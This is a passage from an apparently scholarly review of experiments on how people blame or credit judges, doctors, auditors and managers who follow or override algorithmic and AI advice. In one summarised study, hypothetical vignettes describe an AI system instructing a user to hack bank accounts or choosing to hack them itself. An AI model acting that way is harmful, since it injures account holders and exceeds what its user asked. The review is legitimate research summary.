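The judge does better by overriding in every row, and would do so at any starting level, because Study 1 found slightly less blame per error for overriding than for following. Even allowing for sampling error, the data are compatible with at most about 2 points more blame for overriding. At a starting level of 50, blame would then be 61 for overriding and 59 for following, a ratio of 1.03. Blame could change the decision in that case only if the judge was almost as likely to be wrong by following as by overriding.

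If these figures are right, a judge who fears public blame should make the choice that is less likely to go wrong. For most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, that would have meant following the algorithm.

Study 1 also suggests a third option, avoiding the advice altogether. At a starting blame level of 50, a judge who would be wrong 20% of the time has an expected blame of 10 when deciding alone and 11.2 when making the same decision against an algorithm's advice. The difference is small and Study 2 did not confirm it, but it runs counter to the claim that judges welcome algorithms as political cover.

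These findings do not show that judges lack the incentive. Judges who cite risk scores to protect themselves from blame, as some did in the study by Esthappan, may worry less about the public than about a prosecutor, a newspaper or a higher court. The stories by Ozer and colleagues had no equivalent of Kentucky's statute, so they cannot show whether the public would blame a judge less for following a recommendation written into law.

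### Later experiments

No direct replication of the two studies appears to have been published by early December 2026. Several other experiments address similar questions, and some of their results are in the opposite direction.

In the closest study, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when AI had only found and organised documents, 4.44 when AI had written a recommendation that the reviewer could check and reject, and 3.87 when AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors.

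The drop from 5.56 to 4.44 is a Cohen's d of about 1.3, while the effects in Ozer and colleagues' studies never exceeded 0.28. This larger drop may partly reflect the reviewer's changing job rather than a blame shield. The reviewer who had AI only as a search tool assessed the evidence independently, while the others did less of the work and had fewer chances to intervene. It is reasonable to hold people less responsible for decisions they had less control over. In the drunk-driving stories, the judge always had full authority and only the advice changed.

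Liu and Li warn that their experiment cannot separate these features. Their responsibility score also mixes blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. The experiment had no version without AI and none in which the reviewer rejected the AI's advice, so it tested neither hypothesis as defined here. The result does suggest that a judge who merely signs off on an AI system's work might get some protection that a judge who consults a risk score does not.

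*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) also reports that participants who read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare held the human less responsible when an AI system had contributed. A human adviser reduced responsibility by about as much. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the result is hard to weigh against the other studies. The effect may depend on the type of mistake. Outside advice gives an innocent explanation for a decision that looks racist, but does little to excuse a judge who underestimated how dangerous a drunk driver was.

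The clearest evidence for both hypotheses comes from outside the courts. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and giving 40 of them to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or the AI model GPT-4 urging one choice or the other. A separate group of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points of their own to punish the chooser, who lost three points for each point spent.

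Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish choosers who had received no advice, 4.34 on those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. Both differences from the no-advice group were statistically significant, and it didn't matter whether the advice came from a person or the AI. The effects were small relative to the spread of the answers, with a d of about 0.2 for following advice and 0.1 for ignoring it. Yet choosers who ignored advice received 1.41 times as much punishment as those who followed it, which would be enough to make the invented judge follow the worse advice.

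An increase in blame for overriding advice as small as the one Leib and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected in Study 2. The reduction they found for following advice is harder to reconcile with Study 2, because it would be nearly 6% of the blame scale and the Study 2 data are compatible with a reduction of at most about 1.5%.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the choosers were selfish, whereas the judge was mistaken. Someone who keeps the money after reading an argument for giving it away has had a chance to reconsider, so ignoring the advice reveals something about their character. A judge who releases a dangerous driver may have meant well and misjudged the risk. Judges, unlike the choosers, also have an official duty to decide for themselves, and if participants blame a judge for abdication, that duty is the reason. The methods also differed. Each evaluator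 saw all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which makes the contrast between following and ignoring advice hard to miss, whereas Ozer and colleagues' participants each read only one story.

Evidence also conflicts on whether a human adviser and a machine are interchangeable. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on mistakes in bank lending. Participants assigned the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the employee's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. The experiments were not preregistered. In none of them did the employee work alone, so they can't show whether an AI teammate increases blame compared with having no teammate. The lending decisions were also shared, so participants had to divide responsibility, and it may be easier to assign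 a share to a colleague than to a program. The adviser's identity may matter less when a judge has sole authority.

### Wrongful detention, good outcomes and harsh overrides

Every participant in Ozer and colleagues' experiments read about a lenient decision that ended in a death. The results therefore cover only two kinds of error, following a mistaken recommendation to release and overriding a correct recommendation to imprison. The experiments did not test reactions to a judge who jails someone who would have been harmless, whether on the algorithm's advice or against it.

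The researchers say they couldn't test unnecessary detention because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But a written story can include what the defendant would have done, as Lima and colleagues' stories did. A more realistic story could show the harm another way, for example by having the defendant lose a job and a home before being acquitted.

The missing case that matters most for policy is the harsh override, in which the algorithm recommends leniency and the judge chooses jail. Recommendations for leniency will have little effect if judges can reject them without blame. A plausible example of a mistaken harsh override comes from research reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in which judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misconduct.

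The public may not recognise a harsh override as a mistake even when they learn the outcome. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, about 14% of offenders reoffended when an AI tool and the judge both favoured an alternative to jail, compared with 25.71% when the tool favoured an alternative but the judge chose jail. The lead researcher, Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, takes this as evidence that the tool can identify people who are safe to leave in the community. But the judges may have jailed the riskier offenders, or jail may have made people more likely to reoffend. An observer who hears only that someone committed another crime after leaving jail might conclude that the judge was right to be harsh.

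Ozer and colleagues also had no story in which the driver stayed sober, so we can't tell from their results whether people would praise a judge for a successful override. A judge deciding whether to trust an algorithm may care about praise as well as blame. If people praise a judge more for correctly overriding the algorithm than for correctly following it, overriding is more attractive than it appears from the table of expected blame.

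## Is responsibility divided between judge and algorithm, and is credit assigned like blame?

In Ozer and colleagues' drunk-driving story, participants blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. This result fits better with people assessing each party separately than with people dividing a fixed amount of blame. In the same way, they might fully blame both a drunk driver and the friend who handed over the keys.

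Three competing predictions describe how observers blame a judge when an algorithm contributes to a mistake. Under diffusion, observers shift some blame to the algorithm, so they blame the judge less than one who made the same mistake alone. Under addition, observers blame the algorithm as well, and the judge's blame stays the same. In a "moral crumple zone", observers blame a human who had little control over the system, while the machine and its makers largely avoid blame.

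The table uses invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, to show the pattern each prediction implies when a judge makes a mistake. Without an algorithm, the judge would be rated 60 for that mistake.

| | Blame on the judge | Blame on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffusion** | 40 | 20 |
| **Addition** | 60 | 20 |
| **Moral crumple zone** (the judge has little control) | 60 or more | Near 0 |

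To tell diffusion from addition, researchers need a separate rating for each party and a version of the story with no algorithm. Asking people to split 100 points between judge and algorithm would not work, because every point given to the algorithm would have to come from the judge. To find a crumple zone, researchers must also vary how much control the judge has and check whether blame falls as control does.

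### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, partly because the control room had no direct gauge of a crucial water level and the tank they used to estimate it misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

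Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

These cases show that a crumple zone can form, but Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The idea also includes a judgement that the blame is misplaced, which a high blame rating can't establish without some account of what the person could have done.

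The idea doesn't fit bail judges well. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied rejected 54% of recommendations to detain, so they clearly had control, and blaming them for a bad decision is not obviously a mistake. The idea fits better when a judge has a few minutes per case and a score from a company that won't explain it.

### Bail advisers, human and artificial

Lima and colleagues ran two experiments on how people judge an algorithm's part in bail decisions. In one, 200 people rated advisers to a judge. In the other, 194 people rated the decision-makers in a court where human judges and an AI program took turns deciding bail. Each participant saw four human cases and four AI cases.

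The researchers divided responsibility into eight kinds, counting blame and praise as one. The table gives the human's average rating minus the AI program's, after statistical adjustment, on the scale from −3 to 3. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Kind of responsibility | What participants rated | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has the authority to protect rights or prevent crime | 0.75* | 0.89* |
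| Power | Has the skills to do so | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Task | Has the task of doing so | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | Should make sure it happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Praise | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
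| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants thought that humans had more authority and skill than the AI program, and more of a duty to get the decision right. Yet they blamed the two about equally. They agreed most with the statement that both should justify themselves, an expectation that is hard to meet with a tool like COMPAS, whose workings are secret.

Blame depended much more on what the advice was than on whether the adviser was human or AI. Advice to detain drew 0.88 points less blame than advice to release, a difference about eight times the gap between human and AI advisers. This fits the idea that observers assign more blame for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions, even when they know from the story how the defendant behaved.

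The equal blame is evidence against a pure crumple zone, since participants blamed the program too. But these experiments cannot distinguish diffusion from addition. In the adviser experiment, participants rated only the adviser, and the judge always followed the advice. In the other experiment, humans and the program decided separate cases, so they never shared responsibility for a decision.

People may also blame humans and AI less equally than these results suggest. Lima and colleagues chose sample sizes to detect a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5), so they could have missed a small one. Their participants were also unusually liberal (59% of those rating advisers, compared with about a third of Americans). This could matter because the extra blame in Ozer and colleagues' first study depended partly on participants' politics.

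### Do people share out blame?

Experiments outside the courts come closer to testing this directly, and the clearest case of diffused responsibility comes from a study of driving. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people a story about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive. Each person read one version, which ended in a crash or a near miss, and rated the driver and the assistant separately on a scale from −100 to 100.

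When the car crashed, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive (d = 0.54). They rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was active. The assistant gained more responsibility than the driver lost, so some responsibility shifted from the driver to the assistant, but the total also rose. People still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

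Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning system that did not use AI. They reported no significant sharing of responsibility and concluded that sharing depends on AI. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than for the main result, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points. Participants clearly did not assign responsibility to the ordinary system as they had to the AI assistant, but they may have held the driver slightly less responsible when it was active.

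*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about hacked bank accounts. The results fit the idea that blame adds up across parties better than the idea that the parties divide a fixed amount. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the version most like advice, an AI system told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it. Participants gave the person about 87 points of blame and the AI about 57, a total far above 100.

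In another version, the AI told the person only to make money, and hacking was the person's own idea. The person then got about 94 points of blame and the AI about 26. An explicit instruction to commit the crime therefore raised the AI's blame by roughly 31 points and lowered the person's by only about 7. The comparison with a judge is loose, because anyone should refuse to rob a bank, whereas following a risk score is normally respectable.

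Blame also spread in the same experiments when the human had done less wrong. In one story, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack accounts. Participants gave the user about 50 points of blame, but only about 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's blame but barely changed the AI's. These comparisons use groups from separate experiments, so they are weaker than comparisons within one. If the pattern holds in court, people might blame a judge less when a story names the company behind a risk score than when it mentions only the software.

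Participants also placed a large share of the blame on developers in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). Across three experiments, 1,153 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They rated the system, its developer and the company or hospital using it from 0 to 6.

Participants who thought it made sense to blame a machine gave the system about 1.8 points more blame than those who did not, after statistical adjustment. They also gave the developer 0.3 points more, and the user almost exactly the same amount. If blaming the machine diffused responsibility, these participants should have blamed the humans less, but they did not. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people's views about machines, and people inclined to blame may blame everybody.

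That problem also affects a study of mushroom picking. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 911 participants, who sorted pictures of mushrooms with an AI app, then imagined that its bad advice had led them to poison a friend. In the experiment that compared several culprits, how much people blamed the app was not correlated with how much they blamed themselves. But blame for the app and blame for its developers rose together (a correlation of 0.63), which suggests that many people see a program and its makers as almost the same target.

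Leichtmann and colleagues' other experiment incidentally tested diffusion more directly. Giving people visual explanations of the app's answers lowered blame on the app from 4.15 to 3.72 out of 7. Self-blame rose by 0.19, which was not significant, but it should have risen by about as much as blame on the app fell if blame were a fixed quantity. This is only modest evidence against diffusion, because the reduction in blame on the app did not recur in the later experiment.

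In the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, by contrast, participants held an employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. In one experiment, they also thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI, and this belief statistically accounted for about 5 of the employee's 12 extra points. The overall result looks like a crumple zone, but participants had to divide responsibility on a single slider, so any share for the AI came out of the employee's. The experiments therefore show only that participants assigned less responsibility to an AI system than to a human colleague.

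### Blame follows control

Much of this disagreement makes sense under the Path Model of Blame, a theory by psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. According to the model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and whether it was intentional. If it was an accident, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model with 199 Americans acting as jurors in civil cases about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. For each party, participants answered yes-or-no questions about cause, duty and ability to prevent the harm, and then assigned percentages of fault. The researchers compared pairs of parties who had both caused harm by accident. In 84% of pairs where one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the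 harm, that party got at least as much fault as the other. Shuffling the percentages at random would have produced this result in 58% of pairs.

A judge who receives a risk score keeps both the duty to decide and the power to reject the score. On this theory, observers can blame someone else as well but have no reason to blame the judge less, so blame is added rather than divided. A reviewer who mainly checks an AI system's work for procedural errors has less power to prevent a mistake. Liu and Li's participants did hold such a reviewer much less responsible than one who had used AI only to find and organise documents.

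That drop is evidence against a strong version of the crumple zone, in which people ignore how little control the human has. A weaker version could still be true, because even the lower rating may be more than a reviewer deserves for approving a machine's work. Whether it is depends on how much blame is fair, which a survey can't measure.

Blame placed on an algorithm may also shift to others, because an algorithm cannot lose an election or pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues first let their jurors assign fault to the AI system, the company that deployed it, the person who used it, and the victim. About 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system was not a legal person and asked them to assign fault again, this time only to the other three parties.

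Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. Part of this increase is arithmetic. For example, if a juror gives the AI 15% and the user 35%, removing the AI and scaling up the remaining shares gives the user about 41%. The user's or victim's share rose by more than this rescaling explains in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and the user's did in 16 (17%).

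If the public treats a judge as the "user" of a risk score, some people who blame the algorithm in a survey may shift the blame to the judge once they want someone punished. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from a study of jurors that had no comparison group answering the same question twice, so some jurors may just have changed their minds.

The court evidence, mainly from Ozer and colleagues, favours addition when judges have full authority. Diffusion becomes more plausible as the judge's role shrinks, or when the mistake looks like bias, as in the summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. None of these court studies properly tested the crumple zone by reducing a judge's real control while keeping the title and signature the same.

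### Credit

Longin and colleagues found that people assigned an AI assistant far more responsibility for success than for failure. When the assistant was active, its responsibility rating was 86 points higher if the driver avoided the crash than if the car crashed (d = 1.64). The driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. Separate questions about praise and blame showed the same general pattern.

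The researchers ran the crash and near-miss stories in separate stages, so they did not randomly assign participants to an outcome. But the inactive assistant's rating differed by only 4 points between the stages, so differences between the two groups of participants are unlikely to explain an 86-point gap.

Compared with driving unaided, having an active AI assistant lowered the driver's responsibility for avoiding a crash by 43 points, but lowered responsibility for having one by only 28. Based on the published intervals, the difference is about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 14. Help from AI therefore seems to reduce credit more than blame, though the difference is only just larger than chance could explain.

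*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that people who write with AI bear full responsibility for the faults but only share the credit for the good parts. It calls this the "credit–blame asymmetry", a term from Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023). The drivers, by contrast, lost some of the blame as well as some of the credit.

The asymmetry does not appear everywhere. In Leib and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, a higher score meant that evaluators assigned more responsibility to the adviser and less to the chooser. When choosers followed an AI system's advice, the score averaged 35.0 for generous choices and 35.7 for selfish ones. Both averages were about 2 points higher when the adviser was human. Evaluators apparently gave the AI adviser the same share of responsibility whether the act was good or bad. One possible reason is that a generous person still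 has to give up the money, whereas a driver who gets a timely warning may have little left to do.

When Lima and colleagues asked participants about praise in their court setting, human judges who decided bail got 0.46 points more praise for good outcomes than an AI program that made the same decisions. Between human and AI advisers, the gap was only 0.13 points and was not significant. Lima and colleagues suggest that praise goes to whoever controls the decision, and an adviser only influences it. If they are right, a judge who takes advice should keep most of the credit. The study did not test this, however, because participants rated only advisers and judges who had no adviser.

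This gap matters because credit can change which choice suits a judge. In an invented example, a judge would be right 80% of the time by following the algorithm and 75% of the time by overriding it. Every mistake costs the judge 5 points of reputation. If every correct decision earns 3 points, the judge should follow:

follow: 0.80 × 3 − 0.20 × 5 = 1.40

override: 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.00

Now suppose the algorithm takes part of the credit when the judge follows it, so that a correct agreement earns 2 points and a correct override earns 4:

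follow: 0.80 × 2 − 0.20 × 5 = 0.60

override: 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.75

The judge now does better by overriding, even though doing so leads to 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Blame is the same for both choices, so an experiment that measured only blame would not detect this incentive to override.

Credit may matter little in bail hearings, because a defendant who comes back to court and stays out of trouble does not make the news. It could matter more in sentencing, where a judge might become known for giving people second chances that worked.

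There is almost no evidence so far on whether credit is assigned like blame. Ozer and colleagues, Liu and Li, and Lima and colleagues did not study praise for a judge who followed good advice, or for one who rejected bad advice and turned out to be right.

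## Do experiments on doctors and other advised professionals agree?

Experiments on other professionals agree only in part with the findings on judges. In most experiments on doctors and auditors, when a decision turns out badly, people judge the professional more harshly for overriding advice than for following it. Ozer and colleagues found no such difference for judges. The studies of other professions also disagree about whether following advice makes people judge the professional less harshly, overriding it makes them judge more harshly, or both.

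These studies matter here because few researchers have studied reactions to judges directly. Ozer and colleagues used one story about one lenient decision. Researchers who study doctors have varied the advice, the decision, what participants know about the tool's accuracy, and when the doctor consulted it. Most ask participants to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, because real ones are only beginning to arrive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

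### Accepting or rejecting a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment from March 2020 about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large. Her physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

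Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury. The table gives the average ratings.

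| AI recommends | Physician | Dose given | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose | Accepts | Larger | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Larger | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint, 60.07, in the published paper.)

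Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. For Americans in 2020:

standard dose: 5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22

larger dose: 5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22

Physicians were rated 1.22 points higher when they followed the AI, whichever dose the patient got, and 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Because following the AI mattered more, a physician who accepted an unorthodox recommendation was rated slightly higher than one who rejected it (d = 0.31). These ratings suggest that malpractice law would not deter doctors from following unorthodox AI advice, contrary to what some legal scholars had expected.

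By 2023, following the AI raised Americans' ratings of the physician by only 0.42 points, again the same for both doses. The pattern survived, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect had shrunk by about two-thirds, whereas Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. Opinion may have changed less than the ratings did, because the later study's question was worded differently, referring to "reasonably careful medical practitioners". Among the German public, following the AI raised ratings of a physician who gave the standard dose by 0.30 points but made almost no difference for one who gave the larger dose (0.07). German physicians were more lenient overall towards their fictional colleague, but only 248 took part, too few for precise comparisons.

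In the 2020 experiment, comprehension checks removed about a third of participants, and more from some groups than others, leaving between 284 and 401 people in each. The results were similar with everyone included, so the uneven removal probably did not distort the findings much. A bigger limitation is that neither experiment had a version without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 1.22 points comes from protection for following the advice and how much from a penalty for rejecting it.

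### Missing what the AI found

In a 2025 study published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each person read one of five versions, including one without AI, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The share who sided with the patient is given in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

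| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learn its false omission rate is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learn its false discovery rate is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist did about 17 percentage points worse in the first case and 14 in the second after contradicting a correct AI system. By a standard conversion, both differences are a d of roughly 0.4, larger than any effect of advice in the experiments on judges. Agreeing with an AI system that also missed the problem did not significantly protect the radiologist. But with about 130 people per version, the margin of error is around 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect.

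A false omission rate of 1% means that one in every 100 scans the AI clears contains an abnormality, and a false discovery rate of 50% means that half of its alarms are false. In the brain bleed case, learning that half the alarms were false removed the penalty for contradicting the AI, and learning that the AI rarely missed anything made its agreement a much better defence. In the cancer case, both changes were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, so the effect of disclosing error rates is well supported only for the brain bleed case.

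Bernstein suspects that people end up "thinking that AI is magic", and that telling them the error rates corrects this. That may be part of the explanation, but a 1% miss rate also makes the tool look good. Jurors might reason that a bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system missed it, and that a radiologist had reason to doubt an alarm when half of the AI's alarms were wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because jurors saw each rate with only one kind of advice. Telling them that 95% of the AI's alarms were correct might well increase the penalty.

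The same group published a follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises. This time the AI always flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist always disagreed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found a breach of duty. When the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result without AI, although the new experiment did not test a version without AI.

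Jurors may have favored the radiologist who read the scan twice because looking twice seemed more careful, not because they were rewarding independent judgment. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like "passive deference to the machine", but the radiologist who read the scan once also contradicted the machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to include a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result.

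A judge could do something similar by recording a provisional decision before looking at the risk score, but neither Ozer and colleagues nor the radiology group tested whether this would help the judge. It is also unknown whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too, which is the case most like that of a judge who follows bad advice.

### Earlier studies of doctors and auditors

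Experiments with older software have produced every combination of results on whether following its advice reduces blame and whether defying it adds blame. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates about a doctor's mistake. Participants blamed a doctor who had followed a computer aid less than one who had no aid, and they blamed a doctor who had defied the aid about as much as one who had none. In a smaller experiment, doctors also got less credit for a good outcome if they had used an aid, as drivers did if they had used an AI assistant.

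In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) asked American judges to assess an auditor who had failed to catch an error in a company's accounts. Full use of a decision aid did not reduce the auditor's liability, but incomplete use increased it. Lowe and colleagues (2002) asked jurors to assess auditors and found that following a highly reliable aid reduced liability, while departing from it increased liability. They found almost no effect when the aid was unreliable.

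Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) ran the experiment closest to a real trial, reported in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*. They mailed a DVD of a malpractice case about possible appendicitis to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The aid did not affect whether jurors found the physician liable. But jurors who did find the physician liable chose a harsher punishment if the physician had defied the aid than if the physician had followed it.

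The table shows each result relative to the same professional working without advice.

| Study | Professional | After following | After overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezzo and Pezzo | Doctor | Less fault | About the same |
| Arkes and colleagues | Doctor | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Bernstein, Baird and colleagues | Radiologist | No significant change | More adverse verdicts |
| Anderson and colleagues | Auditor | No reduction in liability | More liability (incomplete use) |
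| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Auditor | Less responsibility | More responsibility |
| Ozer and colleagues, Study 1 | Judge | More blame | More blame |
| Ozer and colleagues, Study 2 | Judge | No significant change | No significant change |

The judge in Study 1 is the only professional in the table whom people judged more harshly for following advice than for overriding it. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with doctors. The Study 1 data are consistent with overriding drawing at most slightly more blame than following (a d of about 0.06). The corresponding difference for physicians was about 0.7 in 2020 and 0.26 in 2023.

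The software's task may also matter. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors saw more negligence when AI, rather than the audit team, chose which irregularities to investigate. Libby and Witz (2024), by contrast, found that using AI could help auditors whose independence looked compromised. Their result resembles the summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in which AI advice reduced responsibility for decisions that looked biased.

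### Why might judges be different?

Jurors can judge a doctor against the standard of care, which is what competent doctors ordinarily do, and they may treat an AI recommendation as evidence of that standard. Tobia and colleagues found some support for this: accepting the advice also made participants more likely to think that most physicians would have done the same. But following the AI helped the doctor just as much when the dose was unorthodox, so the benefit did not depend on the advice matching an existing standard. None of these studies removed the standard of care from a medical story or added one to a story about a judge, so the idea that it explains the difference between the professions is conjecture. Researchers could test it by telling participants that most judges would have given the drunk driver probation.

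The studies also asked different questions, since jurors decide liability while Ozer and colleagues asked about blame. If overriding looked bad because jurors were asked about liability, the mock trial by Arkes and colleagues should have found a difference in verdicts. It found one only in punishment, which is closer to blame. This is the most direct test available, but it has two weaknesses. Only jurors who had already found the physician liable rated punishment, so the groups were no longer fully random. And an early report of the same trial, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), did find more adverse verdicts when a physician ignored an aid that pointed to appendicitis. Nguyen and colleagues found that the factors that ordinarily shape blame predict how jurors rank legal fault, which is another reason to doubt that the two questions produce very different answers.

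People may also expect a judge to exercise personal judgment in a way they don't expect of a radiologist. Ozer and colleagues' tentative evidence of abdication fits this explanation, but they did not compare professions. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compares two professions, academic advising and medicine, in one study. Adding judges to a study like that would test the explanation much better than comparing separate experiments with different stories, questions and years.

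The reliability of the advice may be a better explanation than any of these. Lowe and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and found that it determined whether the aid affected liability at all. Disclosing error rates also changed verdicts in the brain bleed case. In addition, a brain bleed already exists when the AI flags it, whereas a risk score only estimates the chance of a future event. If people regard predictions of crime as weak evidence, they have little reason to excuse a judge who follows one or condemn a judge who ignores one. This would explain the null results in Study 2 but not the extra blame in Study 1. The explanation is untested for judges because Ozer and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the algorithm was.

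### Do professionals use advisers as cover?

Surden's argument depends on what judges expect observers to think. Few experiments study people who must anticipate observers' opinions, but Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch did so with managers in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023). They had 143 managers forecast sales of walking aids after receiving a deliberately poor forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system. Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board, but some were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, no matter how wrong it proved.

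With a human adviser, this escape route reduced the average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76%, so managers stuck more closely to bad advice when the adviser could take the blame. This did not happen with an AI adviser, where the average adjustment was 5.18% without the escape route and 5.99% with it. Managers who felt more at ease interacting with the AI stayed closer to its forecast. The difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 56 managers had the escape route, so the result needs repeating.

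The managers did not use the AI to shield themselves from blame, even though the rules offered them the same protection. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubt that their superiors would accept a machine as a scapegoat. If judges have the same doubt, they would be less tempted by a risk score than Surden fears, and more tempted by a recommendation from a legislature, as in Kentucky. Auditors seem less doubtful. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high.

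## Does using an algorithm lower a judge's standing, and does the task matter?

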